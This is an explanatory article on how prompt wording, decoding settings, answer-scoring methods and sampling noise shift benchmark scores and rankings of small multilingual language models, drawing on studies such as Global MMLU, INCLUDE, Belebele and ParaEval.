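# How prompts, decoding settings and answer scoring distort comparisons of small multilingual language models

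## How a small multilingual model gets its score

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. A small multilingual model has at most about 10 billion and has learned from text in many languages. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, with 3.35 billion parameters and 70 training languages. Such models appeal to people who need Khmer or Hausa on modest hardware, and there are now enough that anyone choosing one has to compare them.

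Comparisons of small multilingual models mostly use two kinds of test. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several answers, usually four, and its score is the percentage it gets right. In a translation test, it translates sentences into another language, and software measures how closely the result resembles a human translation. Each test gives the model one score per language, and these scores are used to rank models.

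To score a model, a team has to choose the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, and the method for reading off an answer. Teams make different choices and do not always publish them. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) surveyed reports on new multilingual models and found that developers had scored the same translation test, FLORES, with three different metrics. Some reports did not state which of a test's languages the developers had used.

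### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be several. Tiny Aya's vocabulary, the full list of its tokens, has about 262,000 entries. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on both the language and the model. Salamanca and colleagues compared four small models and found that SmolLM3-3B splits text into the most tokens, especially in scripts such as Burmese and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. So a 50-token limit, for example, leaves less room for an answer in Amharic than for the same answer in English.

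At each step the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values raise the probability of the most probable token, and higher values make the probabilities more even. To generate text, software either draws a token at random from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0. It then appends the token and runs the model again. Some setups adjust the logits before computing the probabilities. A repetition penalty uses a factor to lower the logits of tokens already in the prompt or output, and a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from them.

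Many small models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Tiny Aya Base and Tiny Aya Global are one such pair. A base model has only learned to continue text, so the tester must write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and replies. Its training input was in a chat template, which uses special markers to divide a prompt into system, user and assistant parts. A tester can include or omit those markers.

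### One multiple-choice item

Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) give a sample question from their reading-comprehension test, Belebele, in *The Belebele Benchmark*. According to a short passage, insects were the first animals to fly, and most can fold their wings back, which lets them hide in smaller places. The question is what this folding ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The correct answer is hiding spaces, but the passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so a reader has to follow it with some care to choose correctly.

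An evaluation harness is software that builds the prompts, runs the models and computes the scores. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is widely used. The harness first inserts the item into a prompt template, which sets the wording and layout. The Belebele template labels the passage "P", the question "Q" and the options A to D, and its last line contains only "Answer:". Five few-shot examples, which are solved items in the same layout with the correct letter filled in, come before the item. Testers call this 5-shot, and zero-shot means no examples. The examples matter a lot for a base model because, after five blocks that end in a letter, a letter is the most likely continuation.

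Even at this stage, papers use different settings, each of them reasonable. Bandarkar and colleagues used English for their five examples, whatever the language of the question. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, wrote the prompt instructions in the language of the question.

The harness then gets the model's answer in one of two ways. In log-probability scoring, the model generates no text, and the harness compares the probabilities of the candidate answers. In letter scoring, it picks the option letter most likely to come right after "Answer:". If B has a probability of 0.31, C 0.22, A 0.10 and D 0.05, the harness picks B, the correct answer, and the model gets the point. The remaining 0.32 is spread over other tokens and doesn't affect the result. In answer-text scoring, the harness compares the full wording of the options by adding up the logarithms of their tokens'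 probabilities.

The other way is to have the model generate an answer. If the remaining 0.32 of the probability is all on one token, "The", greedy decoding starts with "The" and continues into a sentence about insects. A parser, which is code that searches the output for a letter, then has to find B. The model may reach the length limit before it writes that letter, so it may not get the point that the first method awards from the same probabilities.

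Singh and colleagues had to use both methods in one study. They scored open models by log-probability, but the companies behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not provide the probabilities, so they had those two models generate an answer and extracted the letter from it. They advise against comparing the two groups directly, partly for this reason.

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, ran GPT-4o, a large commercial model, on the same exam questions with output limits of 50 and then 512 tokens. Average accuracy rose by 3.1% with the higher limit, but the gain was 17.2% in Uzbek and 13.1% in Armenian, while many languages hardly changed. In the languages with the largest gains, the model had often explained the context before giving the right answer, so the shorter limit could cut it off before it answered. There is no obvious reason to expect small models to do this less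 often.

Scores can also fall below chance when a model has to generate its answer, because an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. A model that guesses among four options should score about 25%, and log-probability scoring gives a weak model a score close to that. Llama 1 with 7 billion parameters, for example, averaged 27.7% over the languages of Belebele. Romanou and colleagues often saw scores below chance in languages whose script was missing from a model's training data, and they attributed this to format. A score well under 25% therefore suggests a problem other than lack of knowledge.

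### The same passage as a translation item

The insect passage comes from FLORES, so it can also serve as a translation item. For its first sentence, "Insects were the first animals to take to the air", the reference is the human Portuguese translation, "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a irem para o ar". In *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025) give a full example of a translation template, which has an instruction to translate the segment between triple backticks into a named language, followed by the segment. They placed three examples before it, sentences from the fable of the fox and the crow, and set the temperature to zero.

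Translation tasks have no list of candidate answers, so the model has to generate text and the harness has to extract the translation from it. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) ran six language models and two dedicated translation systems on 54 target languages and recovered a translation from 99.75% of the outputs on average. But the extracted text can still include a preface or an explanation, which the metric scores as part of the translation.

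The metric in question is usually chrF, which measures overlap in runs of characters:

chrF = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R), with b = 2

Precision, P, is the share of character runs in the output that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of runs in the reference that also occur in the output. Software computes both for runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and averages over the six lengths, as *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes. Setting b = 2 gives recall twice the importance of precision. Most reports multiply the result by 100.

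If a model writes *primeiro* where the reference has *primeiros*, every character sequence in the output also occurs in the reference, so precision is 1. Recall is 0.83, and chrF is 0.86. A metric that compares whole words would score this word 0.

The formula also determines how much surplus text lowers the score. An output with P and R both at 0.6 scores 60. If the model adds an explanation that is as long as the translation and shares nothing with the reference, recall stays at 0.6, precision halves to 0.3, and the score falls to 50. (In reality some letters always match.) Cutting the translation in half lowers the score much more, to 33 if precision stays at 0.6 and recall drops to 0.3.

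chrF is easy to confuse with two related metrics. One is chrF++, which adds single words and word pairs to the character sequences, as *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) explains. The other differs only in the averaging. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) distinguishes a chrF that pools counts over the whole test from one that averages the scores of single segments. The choice matters on WMT24++, a translation test with segments of very uneven length. Vamvas and colleagues count 111 speech segments with 10,157 words and 531 social-media posts with 10,556 words on its German side. Pooling gives the two kinds of text roughly equal weight, while averaging over segments gives the posts almost five times as much weight as the speech.

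### The tests

Global MMLU is based on MMLU, an English exam test in 57 subjects. Singh and colleagues translated its roughly 14,000 questions into 41 languages with Google Translate, then improved the translations where they could. In 14 languages, professionals translated or corrected the text. In 11 more, volunteers worked on part of it, and a language needed at least 50 human-translated questions to be included. The other 16 languages, including Hausa and Shona, have only machine translations. A smaller edition, Global MMLU Lite, has 400 questions in each of 15 languages, all translated or corrected by people.

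INCLUDE avoids translation by using questions from local sources such as school exams, professional licensing tests and driving tests. Romanou and colleagues collected 197,243 of these questions in 44 languages. For routine use, they drew a sample of up to 550 questions per language, INCLUDE-BASE, and a smaller one of up to 250. Because a Greek score and a Persian score come from different exams, INCLUDE is much better for comparing models in one language than for comparing one model's scores across languages.

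Belebele, by contrast, has the same 900 questions in 122 language variants, translated by humans, with passages from FLORES. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes the original dataset as 3,001 English sentences of about 20 words from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, translated to cover 101 languages. FLORES now covers more than 200 languages, and a typical evaluation uses about 1,000 of the sentences. Reviewers checked a 20% sample of each original translation and accepted the translation if the sample scored at least 90 out of 100, according to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024). Belebele's translators still found errors in FLORES, more of them in low-resource languages.

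WMT24++ has the most varied styles of the five, with fan fiction, news, Mastodon posts and transcripts of YouTube videos. It has 998 English segments, of which Marmonier and colleagues count 960 as valid, and human translations into about 55 languages and regional varieties. A second person reviewed each translation and changed 42.8% of the segments on average, so testers can use either the original or the edited translations as references.

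### What counts as error

All of this suggests a simple way to think about a published score:

observed score = ability + effect of the setting + model-by-setting interaction + sampling noise

A model's score combines the ability the tester wants to measure with the effect of the setting, an interaction and sampling noise. The effect of the setting is the amount by which a template or decoding rule shifts every model's score equally. The interaction is how much the setting's effect on a particular model differs from that shared shift. Sampling noise comes from the choice of test questions and, at temperatures above zero, from the random draws used to generate answers.

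An invented case with two models shows why the two middle terms need separate names.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2, shared effect only | Setting 2, shared effect plus interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 43 | 40 |
| Model B | 45 | 40 | 43 |
| Leader | A by 3 | A by 3 | B by 3 |

In the middle column, setting 2 lowers both models' scores by 5 points, so their order stays the same. In the last column, it lowers A's score by 8 points and B's by only 2. The average loss is still 5, but the order flips. Testers often promise matched settings, meaning the same prompt and decoding for every model. This helps because the shared effect cancels when you subtract B's score from A's, but the interaction, the part of the effect that differs between models, does not.

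In the results of Romanou and colleagues, changing the language of the instructions reversed the ranking of two models on INCLUDE-BASE. With instructions in the language of the question, Mistral-7B scored 43.3% and Aya Expanse 8B scored 37.2%. With English instructions and the same questions, Aya Expanse scored 46.0% and Mistral scored 44.9%. The two models had matched settings in each comparison. The team found that the language of the instructions changed how often the Aya models broke the answer format. As far as they could tell, it did not change what the models knew.

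The prompt language can change the size of the gap between two models without changing which one leads. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared EMMA-500, a model built for several hundred languages, with Llama 2 7B on translation under four choices of prompt language. EMMA-500 led in most language pairs under all four, and its lead grew when the prompt was not in English.

It is reasonable to count a broken answer format as a failure of the model, rather than as error in its score, if the model's answers will feed into other software. But this is much less reasonable for the three multiple-choice tests, because their scores are all reported as knowledge or reading comprehension, and readers will assume that is what they measure.

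Sampling noise is the only term with a formula. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 45% on the 400 questions of Global MMLU Lite, this is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way.

| Test | Questions per language | Standard error at 45% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 points |
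| Belebele | 900 | 1.7 points |
| INCLUDE-BASE | up to 550 | 2.1 points |
| Global MMLU Lite | 400 | 2.5 points |
| INCLUDE-LITE | up to 250 | 3.1 points |

The standard error is larger for the gap between two models, up to 3.5 points on 400 questions if their mistakes are unrelated. Models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which lowers this figure somewhat. Averaging over languages also reduces the error, but by less than the number of rows suggests. Belebele's 109,800 rows are the same 900 questions in 122 language variants, and a badly written question is likely to be bad in all of them.

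Adding questions to a test reduces the noise in its scores but doesn't remove the effect of the prompt. Aya Expanse's final lead of 1.1 points over Mistral is a little more than two standard errors, even with 22,635 questions across all 44 languages. Changing the prompt shifted the gap between the two models by 7.2 points, which is far outside the noise, and a test ten times as long would have shown that shift just as clearly.

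### Which settings can act where

Decoding settings govern how software picks the next token. Log-probability scoring never picks one, so they cannot touch it.

| Setting | Log-probability scoring | Generated answers and translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template, chat template | acts | acts |
| Few-shot examples | act | act |
| Scoring the letter or the full answer text | acts | does not apply |
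| Temperature, repetition and presence penalties | do not act | act |
| Length limit | does not act | acts |
| Parser or extraction rule | does not act | acts |

If the harness compared the probabilities of the answer letters, a repetition penalty cannot explain an odd Belebele result, though it may well explain an odd FLORES result for the same model. Templates and few-shot examples are harder to rule out because they change the text the model reads, which can affect every probability it computes.

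## Scoring the answer text: matched English and Spanish models

In answer-text scoring, an option's score depends on its wording as well as its content. A model that has read mostly Brazilian Portuguese gives *ônibus* a higher probability than *autocarro*, though both mean bus, so its score can depend on which word the test uses. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many points a model can lose this way. They trained pairs of small models, one in English and one in Spanish, that should know the same facts, and compared their scores.

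### Two languages, one corpus

The models are base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). The English models were trained on DCLM-EDU, a collection of English web text, and the Spanish models on a translation of the same documents by GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The translation took about 72 hours on 800 GPUs, which is why the team translated the documents into only one language.

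The tokenizers also had to encode a similar amount of text per token in each language. Llama 3.2's tokenizer averages 4.9 characters per token in English but only 3.6 to 3.8 in Spanish, French and Portuguese, so the same number of training tokens covers less text in Spanish than in English. The team built a separate tokenizer for each language, averaging about 5.0 characters per token in English and 5.1 in Spanish.

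These controls removed much of the original gap. On ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science questions, the 1B Spanish model trailed the English one by 14.3 points when both used Llama's tokenizer and the best open web text in their language. A Spanish tokenizer cut the gap to 11.8 points, and training on the translated corpus cut it to 5.9.

Two models trained on the same documents should learn the same facts, so little of the gap between their scores should come from a difference in ability. Janeiro and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining gap to measurement error. This assumes that the translation preserved the facts and that a fact is as easy to learn from Spanish text as from English.

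### Four scores for one option

For a prompt x and an option a with tokens t₁ to t_n, the raw score is the log-probability of the whole option:

raw(a) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(t_n | x, t₁ … t_(n−1))

Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer option usually has a lower total. Three common variants adjust for this:

- per character: raw(a) / number of characters in a
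- per token: raw(a) / n
- PMI: raw(a) − log P(a)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises an option's log-probability above log P(a), its log-probability without the question.

EleutherAI's harness reports accuracy from raw log-probabilities as "acc" and from length-normalised ones as "acc_norm". For "acc_norm", it divides each option's log-probability by the option's length in bytes, which for plain English text equals its length in characters. The harness leaves out per-token scores because they depend on the tokenizer, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. If two models both give an option a log-probability of −12, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into six, their per-token scores are −3 and −2.

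Dividing by length can also overcorrect. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that raw scores tend to penalise long answers and that normalised scores often favour them. Both happen in an ARC-Easy question about identifying a mineral. The log-probabilities come from the 1B English model, and the per-character scores are calculated from them.

| Option | Raw score | Characters | Per character |
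|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the mineral | −11.6 | 17 | −0.68 |
| Dip the mineral in acid | −13.9 | 23 | −0.60 |
| Heat the mineral until it melts | −14.7 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile (correct) | −28.9 | 41 | −0.70 |

Raw scoring picks the shortest option, and dividing by characters picks the longest wrong one. The correct answer comes last both times.

Over the whole test, the 1B models scored as follows.

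| Method on ARC-Easy | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 |
| Generated answer, exact match | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

None of the normalisations closes the gap. PMI has the smallest gap of the four, but it lowers each model's accuracy by about ten points. In the last row, where the models generated their answers, the English lead disappeared. Janeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models have about the same knowledge and that the scoring produces the gap.

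The last row differs from the first four in its prompts as well as its scoring. The first four use zero-shot prompts with English labels, while the generated answers in the last row come from 5-shot prompts in each model's own language.

### English labels in a Spanish prompt

Evaluation harnesses often keep the English labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around a translated question. The Spanish model then has to continue in Spanish right after an English word. Its training text contains few examples of that, so it gives a low probability to the first token of any Spanish option.

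Janeiro and colleagues replaced the labels with "Pregunta:" and "Respuesta:" and compared the log-probabilities token by token. The median log-probability of the first answer token rose by 1.03 for correct options and 0.89 for wrong ones, making those tokens roughly 2.8 and 2.4 times as probable. Later tokens hardly changed (0.04).

Subtracting the same penalty from every option's raw score would not change which option scores highest. Under raw scoring, the English labels can therefore lower accuracy only where the penalty is uneven, and at the median the correct option loses slightly more. With per-character scores, even an equal penalty can change which option scores highest, because a loss of 1 takes 0.2 from an option of five characters and only 0.03 from one of thirty.

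| Prompt (1B, ARC-Easy) | English, raw | Spanish, raw | Raw gap | Per-character gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, English labels | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Zero-shot, own-language labels | 71.6 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 5-shot, own language | 72.3 | 70.6 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 5-shot, own language, with paraphrases | 70.4 | 70.7 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Spanish labels raised the Spanish model's raw score by 1.3 points. Five solved examples in Spanish added another 3.0, while five English ones gave the English model only 0.7. The team's explanation is that a 1B base model has trouble working out what the task is, and that examples help with this. (A later section deals with the language of the examples in its own right.)

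So the prompt accounts for 3.5 of the 5.3 points, even without rephrasing any answers. The English labels are also a clear case of a model-by-setting interaction, because both models were given them but they lowered only one model's score.

The drop depends on raw scoring, however. With per-character scoring, the five examples helped the English model slightly more, and the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.3.

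### Scoring the best of several wordings

For the points that remain, Janeiro and colleagues draw on an idea from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that mean the same thing. GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If the option says "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because most of the probability for the right answer goes to more common names for the United States.

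Holtzman and colleagues proposed a form of PMI as the remedy, and it was the best or joint best scoring method on most of their datasets. It did not win consistently on three of them, including ARC-Easy. They found many stock phrases among ARC-Easy's answers, and scoring by raw probability suits those. This fits the low PMI scores that Janeiro and colleagues got on the same test.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can matter. Ideally, an option's score would be the summed probability of all its synonyms, but nobody can list them all. Even so, if the total probability of strings outside the options is smaller than the margin between the top two options, the competition cannot change which option the model picks.

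ARC-Easy is often far from that limit. On one question about a relationship between organisms, the 1B English model gives "mutualism" a log-probability of −3.6, "parasite-host" (the correct answer) −4.2, "commensalism" −4.2 and "predator-prey" −5.2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.027, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.006. They add up to about 0.06, which leaves 0.94 for other strings, and "mutualism" leads the correct answer by only 0.012.

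ParaEval, the method that Janeiro and colleagues propose, gives each option several wordings and keeps the most probable one:

score(a) = max over the wordings w of a of log P(w | x)

In the example, one paraphrase of "parasite-host" is "parasitism", with a log-probability of −0.5. No paraphrase of a wrong option scores higher than that option's original wording, so the model's answer is scored as correct. In the mineral question, "Streak test" has a log-probability of −10.6, against −28.9 for the original description. The highest-scoring wrong option is still "Weigh the mineral" at −11.6, so this answer also becomes correct.

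Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, wrote five paraphrases for each option, some short and some long. The team removed duplicates and any wording that two options shared. Fluent speakers then checked 20 paraphrases per language and accepted 19 in English and all 20 in Spanish. Scoring the extra wordings adds fairly little computing time. A run with the 1B model took 36 seconds instead of 25.

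Before applying the rule to all options, the team tested it separately on the correct answer and on the wrong options. Adding paraphrases for only the correct answer raised the 1B English model's ARC-Easy score from 72.3 to 79.9, while adding them for only the wrong options lowered it by about 12 points. The team concluded that a large share of wrong answers are mismatches of phrasing.

That conclusion goes too far, because an option with six chances at a high score will beat options with one chance more often, regardless of the model's ability. On MMLU, paraphrasing only the correct answers raised the 1B English model's score from 33.3% to 62.5%, while paraphrasing all the options raised it only to 34.0%. Most of the 29-point gain therefore came from giving the correct answers extra chances.

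The English lead nearly disappears when every answer option has paraphrases. The table shows the lead in points before and after ParaEval, using raw scores and 5-shot prompts in each model's language. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of ARC, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short text.

| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
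| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8 → −0.2 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 0.5 |
| MMLU | 2.7 → 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 3.4 → 0.4 |

The 1B figures are averages over three training runs, so the ARC-Easy gap starts at 2.3 here, compared with 1.8 in the previous table. MMLU is the best evidence in the table because the gaps are large and the test is long. It is also the test where the Spanish scores clearly rise. At 3B, the Spanish model rose from 33.5 to 37.8 and the English model from 37.3 to 38.3. On ARC-Easy, the 3B and 8B models had almost no gap once the prompts were right.

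### Do the two models know the same things?

The translation is the most obvious weak point. Three large models rated 500 translated documents, giving average scores out of 5 of 4.51 for meaning, 4.31 for fluency and 4.44 for completeness. They also flagged some truncated texts. The truncation filter removed only translations shorter than a fifth of the original, so a document that had lost half its content would stay in.

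The Spanish model may have learned less for a second reason. The 1B models all trained on 60 billion tokens, but by the study's counts the ARC-Easy questions take 18% more tokens in Spanish than in English. If the training text has a similar ratio, the same number of tokens covers fewer documents in Spanish.

Evidence from other translated corpora is mixed. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes 2.15B-parameter models trained on three machine translations of the same English documents. In Swedish, the only language with all three, the models scored almost alike on multiple-choice tests. Yet native speakers of seven other languages had rated the largest of the three translation systems well above the smallest. This suggests even a mediocre translation keeps most of what such tests measure. It also means the tests are poor at detecting differences in translation quality,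 and perhaps lost facts too.

Training on translated text seems to affect how well a model learns the language. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained English models with 125 million parameters on text translated from 24 languages. None of them predicted native English text as well as a model trained on native English, and the gap was larger where the translations were worse. The native English model was trained on different documents, so some of the gap may come from their content. Still, a Spanish model trained on translations may be somewhat worse at Spanish. If this lowers its score, that is a measurement error when the score is meant to show knowledge, but not when it is meant to show command of the language.

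The best control in the ParaEval study compares two English models. The team translated the English corpus into Spanish and back, trained another 1B English model on the result, and evaluated both models on the same English tests.

| Test | Original English | Backtranslated | Gap | Gap with ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 70.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 44.5 | 40.1 | 4.4 | −1.3 |

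Differences between English and Spanish can't explain these gaps, because there is only one language. Facts lost in the two rounds of translation still could. But the gap closes when the scorer accepts more wordings, which would be odd if lost facts were the cause, because a paraphrase should not help a model that never learned the fact. This is the paper's strongest argument, and it supports the paper's reading of the ARC-Easy result quite well.

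The HellaSwag result is harder to explain. The backtranslated model went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 ahead, and if the two models know the same things, that lead is an error too. One possible reason is that one language model wrote the paraphrases and another wrote the backtranslated text, so the paraphrases may suit a model trained on similar prose. The team also tried paraphrases from GPT-5 and Gemini, but didn't test wordings written by people.

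The choice of paraphraser matters on HellaSwag. At 8B, the gap between English and Spanish fell from 1.6 to 0.5 with Claude's paraphrases, but only to 1.4 with GPT-5's and 1.5 with Gemini's. On MMLU, all three reduced the 8B gap from 3.4 to 0.4 or less.

### What generation and the maximum can show

Exact match gave both 1B models about 33% on ARC-Easy, less than half of their scores with the options supplied. A metric that misses so many correct answers may also miss a difference between the models. ARC-Easy has roughly 2,400 questions, so the standard error is about 1 point for each generated score and up to 1.4 points for the gap. The observed gap of −0.1 points is compatible with a true gap of 2 points in either direction. This rules out a gap of 5.3 points, but it can't distinguish zero from the 1.8-point gap found with raw scoring and the same kind of prompt.

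The Spanish models did not always catch up on open questions, which are a tougher test because they offer no answer options. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 1B gap fell from 2.2 points to zero after the team improved the prompts and accepted more wordings of the reference answers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, gaps of 4.4, 6.6 and 2.2 points remained at 1B, 3B and 8B. The team attributes these gaps to reference lists that still lack some correct answers. This explanation is plausible, because all the TriviaQA gaps fell below 2 points when large models judged the answers instead.

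Taking the maximum score over paraphrases can also help wrong options. In a question about motion, the 1B English model had correctly chosen "the direction of the motion", which scored −7.2. One wrong option, a long phrase about the amount of distance traveled, had scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4 and won. Across ARC-Easy, ParaEval turned 102 of the English model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. For the Spanish model, the counts were 126 and 124. The gap on this test therefore closed because the English score fell while the Spanish score barely changed.

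The paper suggests that the English model had been winning some questions because the wrong options were clumsily worded. Noise from the extra wordings, which would pull all scores towards chance and so narrow every gap, doesn't explain the result well. ParaEval lowered the English score from 72.3 to 70.4, about 4% of its distance above the chance level of 25%. Shrinking a gap of 1.8 points by 4% would leave 1.7, but the actual gap was −0.3.

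ParaEval also preserves expected differences in scores. On ARC-Challenge in English, the 8B model beat the 3B model by 7.5 points under the standard method and by 8.4 with ParaEval. Llama 3.1 70B, which must have been trained on far more English than Spanish, had a 7.3-point gap between the two languages on this test under the standard method and a 6.3-point gap with ParaEval.

The small remaining gaps depend, however, on taking the maximum over the wordings. Averaging over them instead left a gap of 4.8 points on ARC-Easy at 1B, which is larger than the gap under standard scoring. The stated reason for using the maximum is that a model knows a fact if it can recognise it in any reasonable form. That is a sensible definition of knowledge, but others are possible. The small gaps also depend on using raw scores, since the per-character gap with ParaEval was still 2.5 points.

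### From a language gap to a ranking

People choosing a small multilingual model usually compare several models in one language, so they care less about the gap between English and Spanish than about the gap between two models on the same Spanish questions. The ParaEval study's closest equivalent is its comparison with the backtranslated model, where the order of the models flipped on HellaSwag. Models trained on different mixtures of native and translated text could differ in the same way.

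Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found a reversal of this kind among six Norwegian 2B models that differ only in their training data. Four were trained on native web text and two on machine translations of English. The two translated-data models ranked at the bottom in an evaluation setup that used raw answer-text scoring and at the top in one that used letter scoring. The rank correlation between the two setups was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order.

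The reversal is in the direction ParaEval suggests, because a model trained on translations should be penalised most when the score depends on wording. But the setups also differed in normalisation, metric and how they averaged over tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to answer-text scoring alone.

Even so, letter scoring isn't the safer choice for small models. Qian and colleagues compared setups that differed in a single choice, on 26 two-billion-parameter models in four languages. They looked for scores that rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Answer-text scoring without the options in the prompt won 76% of its comparisons, and letter scoring won 20%. With three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, so letter scoring becomes more useful as models grow, even within the size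 range of small multilingual models.

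## Scoring the answer letter: the space before it and the parser after it

Letter scoring avoids the trouble with wording because every question has the same four candidates. The tester still has to decide which token stands for each letter and, if the model writes out its answer, how software should find the letter in the text.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Llama's MMLU scores there were far below those in Llama's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained that three commonly used programs all produced a 5-shot MMLU score, but each compared different tokens.

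| Program | What it compared |
|---|---|
| Original code, from UC Berkeley | The probabilities of the four tokens A, B, C and D |
| HELM, from Stanford | The most probable token in the whole vocabulary, which had to be the right letter |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | The probability of each letter together with its full option, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch" |

If the right letter is the most probable of the four but the word "Zygote" is even more probable, the original code marks the answer correct and HELM marks it wrong. The harness may mark it either way, because it adds up the log-probabilities of a whole line of text.

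Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. Five of them show the pattern.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Llama 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |

The harness put Falcon 40B above Llama 65B, while the other two programs put it 7 to 8 points below. Among the small models, Llama 7B led Falcon 7B by 9.7 points with the original code and trailed it by 0.8 with the harness. Falcon 7B scored at chance when only the letter counted and about ten points above chance when the option text counted too. It could probably identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters, which fits what Qian and colleagues found for 2B models.

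The prompts also differed slightly, so the tokens do not explain all of the difference in scores. HELM's rule is stricter than the original one, because the correct letter must beat the whole vocabulary and not just the other three letters. Falcon 7B still scored 2.4 points higher with HELM, so something else must have helped it, perhaps the word "Question:" that HELM put before each question. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

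### Where the space goes

Even two programs that both compare the four letters can compare different tokens. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at the space between "Answer:" and the letter. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, and with an underscore standing for a space, the two possibilities work like this:

1. The prompt ends in "Answer:", with no space. The harness compares the tokens "_A", "_B", "_C" and "_D", each of which contains the space and the letter. "_D" is number 423 in the vocabulary.
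2. The prompt ends in "Answer:" and a space, which becomes a token of its own. The harness compares the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". "D" is number 35.

"D" and "_D" (the letter with a leading space) are separate vocabulary entries with separate logits, so the most probable letter can depend on which form is scored, even though the finished line looks the same to a reader.

There are reasonable arguments for scoring the answer letter either with or without the space before it. The options in the prompt start with bare letters, so scoring the bare letter compares the same tokens the model has just read. But the full string "Answer: D" ends in the token "_D", which includes the space, so the model will mostly have seen that form after a colon in training. Published work is split between the two, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software, treats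 the space differently from one test to another.

They ran 15 models, ten of them with at most 8 billion parameters, on the 14,042 questions of the English MMLU with both methods, zero-shot. Every model scored higher with the space inside the letter token. The team checked each gain with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that a model got right under one method and wrong under the other, and 13 of the 15 gains were significant. These are seven of the small models:

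| Model | "X" | "_X" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38 | 70.99 | 1.61 |
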